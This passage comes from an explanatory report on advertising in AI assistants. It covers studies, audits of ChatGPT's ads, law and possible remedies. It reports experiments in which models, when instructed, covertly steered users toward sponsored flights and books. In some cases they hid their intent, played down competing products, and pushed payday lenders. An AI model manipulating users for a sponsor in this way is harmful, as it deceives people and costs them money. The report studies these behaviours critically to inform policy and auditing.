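Only three of the twelve models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of the original 23. The two groups had just two models in common, so this does not contradict the first result, but it suggests that whether most models choose the sponsor depends on which models a researcher tests. The replication supports the more modest finding that a gentle instruction often leads models to recommend a much worse deal.

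The exact percentages are sensitive to errors in how the answers are classified. Both teams used another language model to do this. In an early version of the replication, that model reached its output limit before giving a verdict, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%. Maier and colleagues found two more mistakes of this kind, each changing a result by tens of percentage points.

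The most practical finding was that users could sharply reduce sponsored recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table first. This request, roughly 20 words long, cut the rate from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero for the two from OpenAI. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify.

Asking for a table may work less well outside this experiment, which had only two flights and one important difference between them. A table cannot show a third flight that the assistant never mentions, and users have to suspect a problem before they ask for a table.

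Maier and colleagues do not expect price comparison to solve the problem of harmful products either. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by keyword search, so a warning against payday loans could count as one. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors added less than 2%, but 30 is too few to be sure.

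### How often people follow the advice

The flight experiments had no human customers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what people do when an assistant favours a sponsor. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

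| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

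If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Putting sponsored books first in a conversation did not, on its own, work significantly better than putting them near the top of a search page. Telling the assistant to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, which means it changed the choices of about one person in three. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

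The assistant wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often tailored the description to the reader. The tactics most strongly linked to people choosing the sponsored book were describing the competing books flatly or adding caveats about them. A reader could check every statement about the sponsored book and still miss this steering. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so they cannot be sure which ones changed people's choices.

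#### Why labels helped so little

Participants who saw "Sponsored" labels had also been warned that the assistant would promote some books, yet more than half still chose a promoted book. The reduction of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. Labels could therefore have a modest benefit that the study was too small to confirm, but they probably do not remove most of the promotion's effect.

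The two groups also came from separate experiments, which weakens the comparison. The researchers ran the version without labels in January 2026 and the version with labels in February, starting the day ChatGPT's own ad test began. News about ads in ChatGPT could have made the second group more alert.

Detection was low even with labels, with a score of 35%. The researchers asked participants whether the system had been biased and, if so, which products it had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Some of these people may have seen the labels without thinking the advice was biased, so the score does not show how many overlooked the labels. When there were no labels and the persuasive assistant was not instructed to hide its intent, only 22% of participants became suspicious.

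#### How much harm the steering did

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Most of them still wanted it after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group and by one point in the search group.

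The steering changed many choices without making people much less satisfied with them. This makes sense, because a book sponsored at random should suit a reader about as well as any other, and participants did not have to pay for it. A real sponsor might sell something worse or more expensive.

Wu and colleagues found that models would recommend a bad deal, and Salvi and colleagues found that people often follow persuasive recommendations. Nobody in either experiment spent their own money on the worse option. If people followed advice about flights as readily as advice about books, an assistant that recommended the more expensive flight half the time would cost the average customer about $130. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to be more careful when they could lose $750.

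### Ads that people do not notice

Hidden advertising can improve people's opinion of an assistant. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and worked products into its answers. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. Among those shown labelled ads, 49% noticed no ads. This is apparently 29 of 59 people, so the figure is imprecise. Many participants noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but did not think of this as advertising. Once they learned about the ads, people called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

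The chatbot showed a small disclosure in the corner of the screen. Very few people clicked it, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. People in this experiment thought well of answers that contained hidden ads, so OpenAI's report of stable trust in ChatGPT is weak evidence that its answers are unbiased.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

None of these experiments studied ChatGPT's advertising. The researchers told a model to promote sponsors in its own words, whereas OpenAI says a separate system chooses ChatGPT's ads, in roughly these steps.

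1. **Context.** A language model interprets what the user wants, as Osmundson describes, from the conversation and, where settings allow, from earlier chats.
2. **Retrieval.** The system searches for matching ads, using the advertisers' context hints and web pages.
3. **Nomination.** It puts forward the ads that may appear under OpenAI's rules on sensitive topics and age.
4. **Ranking.** It scores the candidates mainly by how relevant they are to the conversation.
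5. **Auction.** It combines relevance with the advertisers' bids to pick a winner.
6. **Display.** ChatGPT shows the winning ad below the answer with a label.

Advertisers can buy ads through outside companies such as Criteo and Adobe, but OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* states that OpenAI's own system makes every decision about where ads appear. In its help page for advertisers, OpenAI says the auction is meant to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but it does not say how it weighs one against the other.

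### What answer independence covers

Under answer independence, information can flow from the conversation to the ad system but not back. *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarises OpenAI as saying that advertisers cannot influence what the answering model writes.

If this account is accurate, the system prevents the kind of steering that Wu and colleagues tested. A model can follow an instruction to favour sponsors only if it has information about who they are, and by default ChatGPT does not have access to the ads. An airline could therefore win every auction for ads in travel conversations without the answers becoming more favourable to it.

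The promise is less clear about OpenAI's own choices. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT and launched the one that suggested more purchases because it earned more from ads. Someone who asked about back pain would then be more likely to get advice to replace their mattress, rather than exercises to try, and then to see a mattress ad. This would happen because OpenAI sells ads, even though no advertiser had influenced the answer and the ad system was still separate.

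OpenAI's separate promise to optimise answers for helpfulness would rule out training ChatGPT to favour purchases or sponsors. Users cannot check that promise from the answers they receive. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that they would need access to the training data or the process of adjusting the model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT in this way.

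Google, by contrast, can place ads inside its AI Overviews in some markets. But Qiu and Mei knew of no working product that had disclosed using an open auction to put sponsored content into the text of an answer.

### What audits of ChatGPT have found

The study that Friedler and colleagues discuss is the best independent look at ChatGPT's ads. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, held more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

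Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of an ad by about 2%. If that held across a $50,000 difference, the richer account's odds would be a little over a third of the poorer account's. The study could not explain the pattern and did not show that OpenAI targets people with low incomes. But the pattern means any harm from ads could fall more heavily on poorer users of the free plan.

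Marketing companies have looked more directly at the answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that the answer cited the advertiser as a source in 4% of cases. The figure is about 12% in Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

The low figure for ChatGPT fits OpenAI's account but is weak evidence for it, because an answer can recommend a company without citing its website. About one in seven ads had nothing to do with the question, so there was no reason to cite those advertisers. The higher figure for Google does not prove favouritism either, since a large retailer may both buy ads and have a useful website. A better test would compare how often answers recommended the same company before and after it bought ads.

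An example in a Star-Telegram article also supports OpenAI's position. When the marketing firm Floodlight asked ChatGPT about baby carriers, ads appeared for the clothing company L.L. Bean and a sporting goods shop, but the answers consistently recommended Ergobaby, which had not bought ads. If ChatGPT favoured sponsors, it should have recommended the advertisers instead, though a test of one product category proves little.

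The marketing agency Seer Interactive argues in *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* that OpenAI had been preparing ChatGPT for advertising. It analysed 206,412 answers and found that the average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4, starting on 1 December 2025. More than half of the 43 brands it followed became less visible.

The data show that answers changed, but not why. OpenAI updates ChatGPT often, and an answer with more sources could be a better one. The timing also fits the agency's theory poorly, because on 2 December Altman ordered staff to stop working on ads, and ChatGPT had no advertisers to favour until the test began in February.

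### How money could still reach the advice

#### Which topics carry ads

OpenAI can keep ads out of its answers and still show them beside answers where they don't belong. When its test began, it promised to keep ads away from health and politics, but SE Ranking found them with 29% of healthcare questions, compared with 3% in Google's AI Mode. SE Ranking's category may include questions that OpenAI does not consider sensitive, such as where to buy vitamins. Even so, someone with a health problem may be more easily persuaded by an ad than someone planning a dinner.

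Ads are also much more common in some kinds of conversation. The audit with simulated accounts found about one ad for every 35 conversations, while SE Ranking found ads on a quarter of commercial questions. The studies used different questions and accounts, but the difference suggests that shopping conversations are far more valuable to OpenAI. That gives the company a reason to spend more on making ChatGPT good at shopping. Users may welcome the improvement, even if advertising is the reason for it.

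#### Asking ChatGPT about an ad

Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads Breakdown* (2026) lists an "Ask ChatGPT" option among the controls on each ad. Choosing it brings the ad into the conversation. The answer may be fair, but the user is now discussing a product that somebody paid to introduce, perhaps instead of comparing several.

Letting people ask ChatGPT about an ad could also protect them, because it might point out that the product is expensive or unsuitable, which an ordinary banner does not do. Researchers could test whether it does by asking about the same product through an ad and in a fresh conversation, then comparing the criticisms in each answer.

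#### Sponsored agents

OpenAI planned from the start to test more conversational ads, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and in September 2026 it began testing agents sponsored by businesses. An agent that represents a hotel chain cannot be independent of the chain in the way ChatGPT's answers are supposed to be. Its users' main protection is knowing whom it represents.

The closest evidence is the labelled version of the book experiment. People knew that the assistant was promoting certain books, and more than half still chose one of them. But that assistant also advised people on every competing book. A hotel's agent that discusses only the hotel's own rooms is more like a salesperson, and people may be more sceptical of it.

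Users who reach the agent by clicking a labelled ad have chosen to talk to a business. But if ChatGPT suggests the agent during an ordinary answer, the suggestion is itself a recommendation, and answer independence would require that payment not influence it. OpenAI has published too little about the test to show how it handles such referrals.

#### Shopping features and outside tools

An assistant can have a conflict of interest without showing ads. If its provider takes a share of each sale, it is in the same position as the booking company in the flight experiments. Shop assistants such as Amazon's Rufus are already run by a seller, so a customer who asks Rufus for the best kettle should not expect to hear that another shop sells it for less. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that Rufus increasingly features ads too.

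Ads can also reach an assistant through the tools it uses to search or shop. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside services. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 public MCP connections in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 579 of them, or 0.57%.

These ads are rare, but they go directly into the model's input. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65% of their links hid the final destination. The model may not identify a result as an ad, and even if it does, its answer may not disclose this. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often these ads changed an answer.

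An ad-free subscription might not protect users from ads of this kind. The assistant's provider earns nothing from these ads, but a tool the assistant consults may earn a commission. Subscribing to ChatGPT Plus reliably removes only the ads OpenAI itself displays.

### The comparison nobody has published

The obvious test is to ask the same questions on ad-supported and ad-free accounts and compare the recommendations, but no published audit appears to have done this. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, the study with simulated accounts, which examined the ads and who received them.

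The test would need many answers because ChatGPT's recommendations vary even when the question stays the same. If ChatGPT recommended a sponsor in 30% of answers on Plus and 35% on the free plan, researchers would need about 1,400 answers from each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to make sure both accounts used the same model, had no stored memories and appeared to be in the same place. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of a weaker free model for bias toward sponsors.

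A difference would be strong evidence against answer independence if the researchers had ruled out these other causes. Finding no difference would be some evidence against steering only on the free plan, but it would not rule out a preference that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

Researchers could test whether advertising affects recommendations by following companies as they start and stop buying ads, and recording how often ChatGPT recommends each one on every plan. If a company's recommendations rose when it began to advertise and fell when it stopped, while those for similar companies stayed the same, payment would be the most likely explanation. This method would miss a general push towards buying things, because that would help both advertisers and their competitors.

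## What disclosure, advertising limits and audits can do

Users can close a labelled ad, but they cannot tell whether ad revenue influenced how a company trained its assistant. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to address this from outside the company. Each would reduce some of the harms of advertising but not others.

| Remedy | What it could reduce | What it leaves alone |
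|---|---|---|
| Labels on ads and paid recommendations | Steering, if people understand the label and act on it | Data collection, nuisance and pressure for longer use |
| Consent rules for personal data | Use of past chats and purchases to choose ads | Steering, and ads based on the current conversation |
| A cap on ad load | Nuisance, battery and data use, and sometimes the reward for longer use | Steering |
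| A ban on ads near sensitive topics | Selling to people at vulnerable moments | Costs in every other conversation |
| A ban on ads to minors | Most advertising costs for users known to be under 18 | Costs to adults |
| Separation of ad staff from model training | Steering and engagement-seeking that come from training | Data collection and nuisance |
| Independent audits | Broken promises about any of the above | Harms that no law or promise covers |

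### US law on sponsored recommendations

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives people if it says, does or omits something material that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

Suppose an airline pays a provider to have its assistant recommend a $1,350 ticket over a $600 one. Hiding the payment would probably be deceptive, because a traveller would reasonably take the recommendation as a judgement about which flight suits them and might choose differently if they knew about the payment. But the ban on deception does not require the assistant to recommend the cheaper ticket, so recommending a bad deal could be legal if the payment is clearly disclosed.

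If advertisers influenced ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's promise of answer independence could itself be a deceptive statement, as could a false promise about time spent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, could bring such a case without a new law, but it would need evidence from inside the company.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The FTC argues that people expect accurate and objective answers, so a company may deceive them if it designs an assistant to pursue other goals without telling them. A company could reduce its legal risk by disclosing these goals prominently, but not by burying the disclosure in its terms of service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

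This reasoning would fit a hidden sponsor well, but the FTC's announcement (2026) emphasised "undisclosed ideological objectives" and state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The FTC took comments until 31 July. The law firm BCLP writes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that policy statements are the least binding of the FTC's tools, so even a final statement would have limited force.

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), oppose the proposal. They argue in joint comments that the First Amendment protects companies' choices about what their models output, and that the government may not decide which answers are accurate enough. They accept that the FTC can police marketing claims and data practices. A rule against falsely promising that ads won't influence answers is therefore easier to defend than a rule about which products an assistant should recommend.

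The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Those subjects could include the use of conversations for advertising, but the report does not mention ads. New York's separate subpoena to OpenAI does cover ads.

### What EU law adds

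Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This is little help to someone who has chosen to open ChatGPT, and it doesn't show who paid for a recommendation.

The EU's Digital Services Act has more specific rules, which require online platforms to label each ad, name the advertiser and explain the main reasons a person is seeing it. Platforms may not target ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as their health, or by profiling minors. But these rules may not cover assistants, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant does not clearly do that. An assistant's search feature might instead fall under the Act's rules for very large search engines, which must keep a public archive of their ads.

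The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies more clearly to assistants. A company that relies on consent must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give, and people can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing. When OpenAI brought ads to the European Economic Area, it did not initially offer personalised ads there. It therefore did not use past chats to choose ads, but it could still use the current conversation. Consent rules also do not stop an assistant from favouring a sponsor.

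### Senator Markey's questions

On 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ad test, US senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

In his letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026) acknowledged that placing labelled ads below answers was an important safeguard, but he was more concerned about influence that a label would not reveal. An advertiser could pay a developer to train its model more heavily on certain commercial content, and users would have no way of knowing. Markey asked whether OpenAI had made or intended to make any such deal, what it would tell users if it did, and whether it had tested its recommendations for manipulation.

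He also asked whether a conversation about a crisis could influence ads shown later in an unrelated chat. Keeping ads out of the original conversation would not prevent this. He gave the companies until 12 February to reply.

OpenAI's later documentation answers some of his questions. It confirms that OpenAI uses conversations to help choose ads, and that advertisers can upload their own customer lists. It does not include results from any test for manipulation.

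### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Markey introduced a bill in March that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The Senate Commerce Committee voted to advance it on 5 August, after removing a provision that would have let individuals sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). To become law, the bill would still need the approval of both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.

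The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), in Markey's substitute text for the committee, has two bans on commercial influence over users a company knows are under 18. The company may not advertise to them, and it may not let the assistant recommend a product to them if a financial connection with the seller materially affects the recommendation's weight or credibility. The second ban would cover a hidden commission as well as a visible ad. It might not cover a general push towards shopping, because it requires a connection with a particular seller.

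The bill would also, by default, limit an assistant's use of a minor's personal data to a single session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. It would ban some methods of increasing engagement: push notifications, rewards for frequent use and unprompted messages. The text also includes the phrase "any form of solicitation of engagement", which might cover an answer that ends by offering to continue.

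These rules would apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make it reasonably clear. OpenAI already promises not to show ads to people it predicts are under 18, so the bill would turn part of that promise into a duty that the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that separate rules for minors could lead companies to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone. It would prefer the same privacy protection for all users, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*. Public Knowledge supports the bill, partly because it does not require age checks, which have led courts to strike down similar laws. The two groups agree about the FTC's proposal but disagree about this bill.

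Another Senate proposal, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), relies more on parents. Its summary warns that companies may use children's data for targeted advertising, and proposes parental controls and privacy safeguards. The bill was still awaiting committee action when eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* described it.

### Why honest labels can cost the provider money

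*When AI Advertises* (2026), by Haofei Qin, Mingfeng Lin and Han Zhang, examines how advertising labels affect trust. According to Ji and colleagues' summary, users trusted the AI less when an advertising disclosure accompanied a product they had explicitly asked for, because the AI seemed less neutral. The effect might be different for an ad unrelated to the user's request.

A small loss of trust could cost a provider more than an ad earns. In the earlier example, a new subscriber was worth $317. If one labelled ad lowered a free user's chance of subscribing by one in 5,000, the provider would lose 6.3 cents on average, slightly more than the 6 cents an ad earned at ChatGPT's launch price. A hidden ad would avoid that loss unless someone exposed it. Voluntary labelling therefore puts an honest provider at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to make labelling compulsory.

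Users are right to trust an assistant less after seeing an ad label if a sponsor has influenced the advice, but if the ad system is truly separate, the label may make them doubt a sound answer.

The wording of a label also matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two notices on people talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions. One used the European Commission's "AI generated" badge. The other warned that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion and would do so with facts, evidence and expert views. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

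In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), warnings had little effect on how much an AI adviser's advice influenced people. A basic notice that the adviser was an AI did not measurably change how people saw it. A warning about sycophancy lowered trust and reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw the warning at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of those who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

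Explicit labels can therefore reduce users' trust in a company and their return visits without protecting them much. A label for a paid recommendation would probably be more useful if it stated the conflict of interest directly, for example "This airline pays us when you book". Maier and colleagues found that users can also partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison first.

Any labelling rule also has to define an ad. In December 2025, before the ad test began, ChatGPT showed some paying subscribers app suggestions that looked like ads, and OpenAI denied that it was testing ads. A rule based on whether the provider has a financial interest in a suggestion would be harder to avoid than one based on what the suggestion looks like.

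### Capping ad load

In Ji and colleagues' model, a moderate cap on ads can be better for users than either banning ads or leaving them unlimited. How a regulator defines the cap also affects how much the provider gains from longer use.

Suppose one rule allows two ads per user per day, and another allows ads after 20% of replies. The table uses the earlier figures of 6 cents per ad and 0.33 cents to compute each reply, and assumes the provider sells every ad each rule allows.

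| Messages in a day | Profit with two ads per day | Profit with ads after 20% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 20 | 5.4 cents | 17.4 cents |
| 40 | −1.2 cents | 34.8 cents |

The daily limit and the percentage limit have the same effect on someone who sends ten messages. Beyond that, the provider loses money on each extra message under the daily limit, but can earn more from a longer conversation under the percentage limit. A daily limit would still reward the provider for bringing people back the next day.

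Neither rule prevents steering. A provider that can show only two ads has more reason to make each one valuable, perhaps by encouraging conversations about expensive products. It could also make the ads larger, so a cap might need to limit their size as well as their number.

### Keeping ads away from sensitive topics

A ban on ads in conversations about sensitive topics targets those where a commercial suggestion could do the most harm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a model can reliably identify sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions. SE Ranking found ads beside many healthcare questions, which somewhat supports that concern, though its definition of healthcare may be broader than OpenAI's.

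Even an accurate filter for keeping ads out of sensitive conversations would make many mistakes. Suppose 5% of a million conversations are sensitive, and the filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would miss 2,500 of the 50,000 sensitive conversations. It would also block ads in 47,500 ordinary ones, so half of the conversations without ads would not be sensitive. A stricter filter would miss fewer sensitive conversations but block ads in more ordinary ones, which gives the provider a financial reason to be less cautious.

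Regulators could require the provider to report both kinds of error, based on a random sample that outsiders have checked. They would also have to decide what counts as sensitive, since debt and divorce can leave someone as vulnerable as an illness does. The rule would have to restrict what information the ad system can take from a sensitive conversation, as well as where ads appear, to prevent the delayed use that Markey asked about.

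### Separating ad staff from model training

NYU Stern also proposes strictly separating the people who optimise ads from those who train the model to behave as intended. Newspapers have traditionally kept reporters apart from advertising staff for a similar reason.

Separating the advertising and training teams would make it harder for an advertiser's request to reach the people training the model. But both teams answer to the same executives. If the company chooses between finished models partly by how much ad revenue they bring in, it can favour a more commercial one even if the two teams never speak.

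A rule about what information a company can use in training and launch decisions would therefore be more useful than one about how the company is organised. It could ban the use of data on ad revenue, ad clicks and sponsors' identities in training, and exclude ad revenue from launch decisions. The company could still measure the revenue afterwards to plan its budget. The rule would not stop it from pursuing engagement to sell subscriptions.

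### What an auditor would need to see

Qiu and Mei set three practical tests for commercial influence. Outsiders should be able to identify it, estimate its effect, and contest it by discounting, limiting or reversing it. They define the effect as

effect = P(product | commercial intervention) − P(product | no intervention),

where P is the probability that the assistant recommends the product to the same kind of user in the same situation. If an assistant recommends a mattress in 32% of answers with the intervention and 25% without it, the effect is seven percentage points.

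An auditor would need several kinds of evidence to measure this, because each one misses something.

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | The definition and weight of every reward signal, the instructions for human raters, and any purchase or ad data in the training set | Whether training favoured sponsors, shopping or longer conversations |
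| Launch metrics | Results for every version the company tested, including those it rejected, with quality scores, return visits, ad revenue and the reasons for each decision | Whether the company accepted worse answers for more revenue |
| Matched answers | Replies to the same questions from ad-supported and ad-free accounts, with the model version, hidden instructions and memory settings | Whether the free plan treats sponsors differently |
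| Commercial agreements | Contracts with advertisers and shops, including commissions and any terms about training data | Which companies the assistant might have a reason to favour |

Disclosing only the names of the reward signals would not be enough, because a signal called "shopping satisfaction" could favour purchases even though its name doesn't mention ads. An auditor could test the signal on 1,000 pairs of replies that independent judges rated equally helpful, where only one reply in each pair suggests buying something. A neutral signal should score the shopping reply higher in about half the pairs, and random variation would usually keep the number between about 470 and 530. A result of 560 would therefore be very unlikely to be due to chance.

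Comparing matched accounts would not reveal a preference that the company had trained into the model used on every plan. To find it, the auditor would need to compare the model with an earlier version or with one trained without the commercial signal.

That comparison is difficult. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model, so no neutral version exists to compare it with. The auditor would have to change only the commercial influence. Deleting a hidden instruction is easy, but retraining a large model for an audit could be very expensive. Testing the reward signal is a cheaper substitute for retraining.

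The auditor would also need to choose the questions and dates without warning the company, and to publish the findings without its approval. To protect users' chats and trade secrets, the company could reasonably remove personal details and provide access on its own computers. The whistleblower protection in the U.S. Senate bill could help reveal pressure that staff never wrote down, though it covers only violations of that bill.

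### Free access and who pays for it

The main argument against strict limits is that they could take a useful service away from people who cannot afford a subscription. Many people also seem willing to accept advertising in exchange for a free service. PSE Consulting surveyed 4,250 adults in Britain, the United States, France and Germany who use AI when they shop online. According to TechRound, 43% preferred a free shopping assistant with recommendations influenced by advertising, while 27% would pay for an impartial one. The question described openly biased advice, which is worse than what OpenAI says it offers. But people may choose differently once they know how much the bias costs them.

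Free access to ChatGPT does not yet depend mainly on ads. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly 5% of them pay, which leaves about 1.14 billion free users. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that computing replies costs $5 a year per free user, or about $5.7 billion a year in total. Ads brought in about $2 billion a year before the holidays, so other income and investors covered most of the cost.

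OpenAI could replace that $2 billion by raising its other revenue, about $48 billion a year, by roughly 4%. It could, for example, adopt Zoë Hitzig's proposed surcharge on businesses that use AI to do work people once did. Higher prices might drive some customers away, though, and a smaller company might have no profitable business to draw on. Governments could also pay for basic access, as they do for public libraries, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

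The argument for ads will become stronger if OpenAI's plans succeed. Kaiser and Schulze calculated that its projections imply about $40 of ad revenue per free user in 2030, which would be much harder to replace. OpenAI could also use that money to offer free users better models and more messages, so a ban might leave them with a basic service rather than none. That service might resemble ChatGPT's existing free option without ads, which allows fewer messages.

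Loss of access is a much weaker objection to disclosure, audits or a ban on paid influence over answers. If OpenAI already keeps advertisers from influencing its answers, a law requiring this would cost the company little beyond the expense of proving it.
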